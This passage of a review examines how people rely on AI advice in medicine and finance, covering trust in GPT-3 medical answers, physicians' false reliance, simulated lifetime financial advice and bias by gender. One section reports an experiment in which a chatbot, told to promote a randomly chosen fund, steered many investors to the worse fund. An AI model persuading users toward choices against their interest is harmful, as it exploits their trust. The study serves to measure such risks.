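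The models alone were often wrong about how urgently a patient needed care, so perfect communication would not have solved everything. All three models are also out of date, and a newer chatbot might draw out more of what the user knows. *SymptomAI* (2026), a trial of five versions of a symptom chatbot with 13,917 users of the Fitbit app, is based on the hypothesis that instructing the chatbot to ask follow-up questions will make its diagnoses more accurate.

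### Judging a finished answer

Lay readers have trouble judging whether a medical answer is right, even when they don't have to describe symptoms themselves. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 answer 150 patient questions that doctors had answered on the website HealthTap. Four physicians rated the accuracy of each GPT-3 answer as "yes", "maybe" or "no". The researchers used these ratings to put 56% of the answers in a high-accuracy group and 44% in a low-accuracy group.

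In the main experiment, 96 people each read ten answers without knowing who or what had written them. They imagined being the patient, and gave most of their ratings on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Answer | Judged valid | Trustworthiness | Would follow the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| GPT-3, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| GPT-3, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |

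Readers rated the high-accuracy answers significantly more valid and trustworthy than the doctors' answers. The low-accuracy answers did not differ significantly from the doctors' on either measure, and readers were about equally willing to follow all three kinds.

Judging by the averages, readers could barely tell GPT-3's better answers from its worse ones. A rough conversion from the published averages, which assumes the trust ratings followed a bell curve, would turn the 0.2-point difference into an AUC of about 0.56, where 0.5 is guessing. Steyvers and colleagues measured a similar AUC, 0.59 or 0.60, with exam questions and trivia.

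The results are weaker evidence that people trust dangerous advice. An answer with three ratings of "maybe" and one of "yes" counted as low accuracy, so some of these answers were doubtful rather than wrong. The physicians who sorted the answers also seem to have known that GPT-3 had written them, which may have made them harsher. When Shekar and colleagues had other physicians rate answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy between GPT-3's answers and the doctors'. The doctors' answers were short replies written for a website, some with typos, so they were not a very demanding comparison.

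GPT-3's answers didn't always sound confident. One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would cure air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, and explained that the usual treatment is a tube to drain air from around the collapsed lung. GPT-3 wrote that the surgery might help but "this is not guaranteed". That hedge would lead a patient to think the outcome is uncertain, when they need to know that this is the wrong operation.

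In another experiment with 100 people, Shekar and colleagues randomly assigned labels saying that the answers came from a doctor, from AI, or from a doctor with AI assistance. Readers trusted GPT-3's high-accuracy answers more when they thought a doctor had written them. The label made no significant difference to trust in GPT-3's low-accuracy answers.

### When the reader is a doctor

Despite their expertise, doctors also follow some wrong answers from language models and reject some right ones. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared physicians' answers before and after they saw a language model's advice. Physicians adopted the model's answer 64% of the time when they were wrong and it was right, and resisted it 65% of the time when they were right and it was wrong.

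These averages conceal a large difference between advice with a supporting citation and advice without one:

| Advice | Followed when the model was right and the physician wrong | Followed when the model was wrong and the physician right |
|---|---|---|
| With a supporting citation | 77% | 65% |
| Without one | 34% | 8% |

Physicians accepted far more of the correct advice when it came with a supporting citation, but they also abandoned far more of their own correct answers. Without a citation, they rejected nearly all the wrong advice and about two thirds of the correct advice. They were not well calibrated in either case. The citations were not assigned at random, so answers with good citations may also have been more persuasive in other ways.

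By contrast, in the trivia tournaments that Gor and colleagues studied, explanations that cited specific clues helped players abandon wrong answers. The results may differ because players had the clues in front of them, while a medical citation refers to a document that takes time to read. A medical citation can also be real and relevant even when the recommendation is wrong for the patient.

### A lifetime of following financial advice

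Financial advice is harder to score than a diagnosis, because a good investment can lose money and a reckless one can do well. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by simulating many lifetimes. They asked 1,000 US adults to describe their finances to a chatbot and to write one request for advice on spending and another on investing. They kept the prompts of 952 people. The requests averaged 27 words, and only about a third of people gave any dollar amounts when describing their finances.

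The researchers then created 1,000 simulated people who started adult life at 22 with no wealth. Every year, each was assigned a prompt written by a real person of similar age, income and employment status, with the figures changed to fit. GPT-5.2 answered the prompt, and a smaller model turned the answer into amounts to spend, save and invest. The simulation then drew pay changes, job losses and market returns at random, based on US data.

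In one example, the prompt came from a 25-year-old who wanted to go out more without sacrificing savings. The simulated person who received this prompt was 26, with an after-tax income of $62,223. GPT-5.2 recommended an emergency fund, automatic investing and a separate account for fun. The second model translated this advice into $44,378 of spending and $17,845 of saving, with most of the savings in a diversified share fund.

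Following such advice would improve on what many people do now. A third of the respondents owned no shares, and in every age group more than a fifth had less than $10,000 in financial wealth. In the simulation, virtually everyone had more than $10,000 by the age of 30, and nearly everyone owned shares, mostly through diversified funds. After about 45, they gradually reduced the proportion of their wealth held in shares, as standard economic theory recommends. "We were somewhat surprised by how good the advice was," Choukhmane told Vereckey in *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*.

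The lifetime comparison overstates the benefit of the chatbot's advice, because the simulated people followed it every year and the model left out matters such as housing and insurance. A fairer comparison applies the advice once to each respondent's actual finances. In that comparison, the proportion of people who own shares would rise by about five to ten percentage points, and the average proportion of wealth held in shares by about five points. These improvements are useful, but much smaller than those from following the advice every year for a lifetime.

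### Shortcomings behind sensible advice

The advice also had faults that an ordinary user would be unlikely to notice. It told people to save so much that a standard economic model could explain it only by assuming that they value future enjoyment more than present enjoyment. Such models multiply the value of enjoyment *t* years from now by β*ᵗ*, and β is normally below 1 because people prefer to have things sooner. The β that best fitted GPT-5.2's advice was 1.034, which makes enjoyment 30 years from now count 2.7 times as much as the same enjoyment today (1.034³⁰).

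Saving too much is a relatively mild mistake, and Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that a high target might even help people who tend to fall short. The advice on unemployment is harder to defend. When simulated people lost their jobs, their income fell by about half, and the advice led them to cut spending by a similar proportion even when they had plenty of savings. Getting through a bad year is one of the main reasons to save. Retired people also received overly cautious advice, with more than 98% of recommended withdrawals at or below 4% of assets, a familiar rule of thumb.

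GPT-5.2's advice also rarely included rebalancing investments. It typically covered where to put new savings but not whether to move existing money, so people's exposure to the stock market rose and fell with share prices. For example, suppose someone wants 60% of her money in shares and has $60,000 in shares and $40,000 in bonds. If the shares rise by half, she has $90,000 in shares out of $130,000, or 69%, and would have to move $12,000 into bonds to return to 60%.

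Better prompts fixed some of these problems. When Choukhmane and colleagues supplied full financial details and asked for advice based on economic theory, spending fell less after a job loss and the estimate of β dropped to 0.99, but rebalancing hardly improved. With the ordinary prompts, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra, a newer OpenAI model, had much the same strengths and weaknesses.

The same person could also get noticeably different advice by asking again, but could not tell this from a single answer. Over five repetitions, the recommended proportion of wealth in shares typically had a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points.

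The advice also varied with who wrote the prompt. Prompts by people who had never used AI for financial advice led to 5.7% less wealth at age 60 than prompts by those who had. The shortfall was 4.1% for women compared with men, and also 4.1% for people who made at least one mistake on a financial literacy test compared with those who made none. The people who know least about money therefore get somewhat worse results from the tool that might help them most, although following its advice would probably still improve on their current habits.

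To find out why women received different advice, the researchers added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to otherwise identical prompts. In a single year, the recommended share of diversified stocks was 1.5 percentage points lower for prompts written by women and labelled as women's than for prompts written by men and labelled as men's. The wording accounted for about two thirds of this difference and the label for one third. Vereckey's article applies this split to the gap in lifetime wealth, but Choukhmane and colleagues caution that their test does not show how much of that gap comes from each.

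All these figures describe what would happen if people followed the chatbot's advice. The researchers did not test whether people would follow it, or whether they would follow only the good parts.

### A chatbot that promotes the worse fund

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, gave people a choice with a provably better option. Participants decided how much of an income of 100 units to invest in each of six periods, then chose between two funds that followed the same fictional share index. Fund A took a fee of 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value. Fund B took 6 units from each payment and 3% of the final value. If someone pays in *x* units per period, the final value of each fund is proportional to

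$$A:\;0.91\,(x-2)\qquad\qquad B:\;0.97\,(x-6)$$

The index affects both funds equally, so it doesn't change which one is better. Fund A is better for someone who invests 50 units (43.7 against 42.7), and Fund B is better for someone who invests 100 (91.2 against 89.2). The two are equal at about 66.7 units.

Without advice, 64% of people chose the better fund. Others first talked with GPT-5 mini, which the researchers had told to promote one of the two funds, chosen at random. A third group consulted other participants, who earned £2.50 if the investor picked the fund they were promoting. These are the shares who then chose the better fund:

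| Adviser | Promoted the better fund | Promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87% | 34% |
| Chatbot presented as the investor's bank's | 90% | 35% |
| Ordinary participant | 80% | 49% |
| Professional financial adviser | 82% | 38% |

The chatbot persuaded more people than ordinary participants did, whether its advice was good or bad. It seemed somewhat more persuasive than professional advisers, but only 200 investors talked to an adviser, and when both promoted the worse fund, the difference could be due to chance.

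When the researchers asked GPT-5 mini simply to find the better fund, it succeeded in 99% of 1,000 trials. The harm therefore came from its instructions and not from a lack of ability. If *q* is the share of cases in which a chatbot promotes the better fund, people do better with it than alone when

$$87.2\,q+34.4\,(1-q)>63.7,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad q>0.55$$

A chatbot that promoted the better fund 99% of the time would lead about 87% of people to choose that fund, assuming it argued as effectively. Following its advice would be an excellent policy on average. Lange discusses this track-record argument, which holds only as long as users are right about whose interests the chatbot serves.

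Telling investors about a conflict of interest did not protect them. In the bank version, they knew that the participant playing the bank would receive a bonus depending on their choice, yet they followed the chatbot just as often. People in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment did become harder to persuade when warned about political bias, but they were told which side the chatbot was against. Greubel and colleagues' investors did not know which fund would earn the bonus, so they had a reason to doubt the advice but did not know which way to adjust.

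Bad advice also swayed people who could have chosen well alone. Among people who invested at least 67 units, for whom Fund B was better, 88% chose it without advice, but only 48% did when a chatbot promoted Fund A. Many may have preferred Fund B just because its percentage fee was lower, without working out the total cost, and it is easy to argue someone out of such a rule of thumb. People who invested less gained the most from good advice. Only 28% of them found the better fund alone, compared with 74% after the chatbot promoted it and 86% after the bank's chatbot did.

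The small stakes may explain some of this compliance. At the average return, choosing the worse fund would have cost someone who invested 100 units about 6p, and someone who invested 50 about 3p. Over decades, a similar difference in fees could cost a real saver thousands of pounds, which might make them check more carefully. But the loss would be just as hard to notice, because a fund with higher fees can still grow every year.

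The transcripts give some reason to doubt that a confident tone explains the chatbot's influence. On a standard measure of confident, high-status language, the human advisers scored higher on average than the chatbot, though they persuaded fewer people. The chatbot's language was more analytical. The researchers also had GPT-5 mini, the model behind the chatbot, rate how persuasive each adviser was, without telling it which advisers were human. The chatbot's higher ratings accounted for much of its advantage, and ratings by Claude Haiku 4.5 gave similar results. But these ratings don't show what made the arguments persuasive. Greubel and colleagues did not vary tone separately, so people may also have responded to knowing that their adviser was an AI.

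Investors did have some sense that bad advice was worse. They rated their satisfaction with the neutral chatbot at 4.08 out of 5 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. Greubel and colleagues suggest that firms could use unusually low ratings to decide which advice to audit. A difference across hundreds of people may be useful to a regulator, but it does little to help an individual investor who feels fairly satisfied judge the advice they received.

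In a smaller experiment, people's trust did not reflect the quality of the advice. Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, 2025) had university participants play investors with particular preferences, such as steady dividends. Each participant discussed four stocks with a chatbot and ranked them. The researchers compared the rankings with an expert's, using a correlation from −1 (reverse order) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (same order).

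The average correlation was 0.11 with a chatbot that knew nothing about the investor and 0.31 with one that had first asked about the investor's preferences. But when the chatbot had misunderstood those preferences, the correlation was −0.23, so people tended to favour the wrong stocks. As in the Oxford trial, some of the trouble began with users who didn't know how to describe what they wanted. Participants rated the two chatbots as equally competent (5.69 out of 7). They were also keener to use an extroverted version than a conscientious one, although their rankings were further from the expert's with the extroverted version. The study analysed only 60 people and used a small model that is now old, so the exact numbers matter less than the finding that participants' trust did not reflect a visible difference in results.

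### The cost of ignoring good advice

*The Decision to Verify* (2026) notes that rejecting good advice can do as much harm as accepting bad advice. But rejecting good advice seldom produces a dramatic error to report.

Underreliance can even be the larger problem, as the results for physicians show. They failed to adopt the model's right answer about 36% of the time and adopted its wrong answer about 35% of the time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a physician and a model disagree on 100 cases, and that the model is right in 75 and the physician in 25. Underreliance would then cause about 27 errors (75 × 0.36) and overreliance about nine (25 × 0.35). As a model improves, a larger share of the remaining errors comes from rejecting its right answers. In this example, a general warning to be sceptical would reduce the errors from overreliance but increase the more common errors from underreliance.

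*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment at one of Germany's largest savings banks in which customers lost money this way. The researchers gave customers visiting a branch money and invited them to invest it in personal loans. Customers made a first decision, received advice and then made a final decision. The advice came either directly from a machine-learning model or from a banker who had seen the model's recommendation and had the final say on what to advise.

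The bankers changed some of the AI's recommendations but did not make them better or worse on average. Customers still followed the bankers' version more closely, especially for riskier loans, and ended up better off. Those who received the AI's advice alone missed part of that gain because they were less willing to follow it.

For a third group, Yang and colleagues presented the bankers' version as human advice, without mentioning AI. These customers followed it about as closely as those who knew that AI had helped. This suggests that customers did not think combining a banker with AI made the advice especially accurate. A follow-up online experiment pointed instead to emotional trust, meaning that people felt more comfortable with advice when a person was involved. The model could not discuss its recommendations as a chatbot can, so customers might have relied more on a chatbot.

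People also prefer medical advice from humans. According to the review of health chatbots, people in experiments said they would follow a chatbot's advice less than a physician's. They also trusted a physician less, and were less inclined to seek care, if the physician used AI to help with the diagnosis. Most of this evidence concerns intentions, and people may behave differently when they have a worrying symptom and no appointment. If they do avoid a doctor who uses an accurate tool, they could delay their treatment.

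People can also reduce the value of good advice by adjusting it. Choukhmane and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Moss and others, which found that customers of an AI investment service acted on its recommendations, but those who intervened more had worse returns for the risk they took. This is only a correlation, and people who like to intervene may also invest differently in other ways.

Having a person approve the advice, as the German bank did, can help customers accept good recommendations but would not necessarily help them reject bad ones. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a banker's involvement makes people more receptive to AI advice "for better or worse". When Greubel and colleagues paired investors with a professional adviser who promoted the worse fund, most of the investors chose it.
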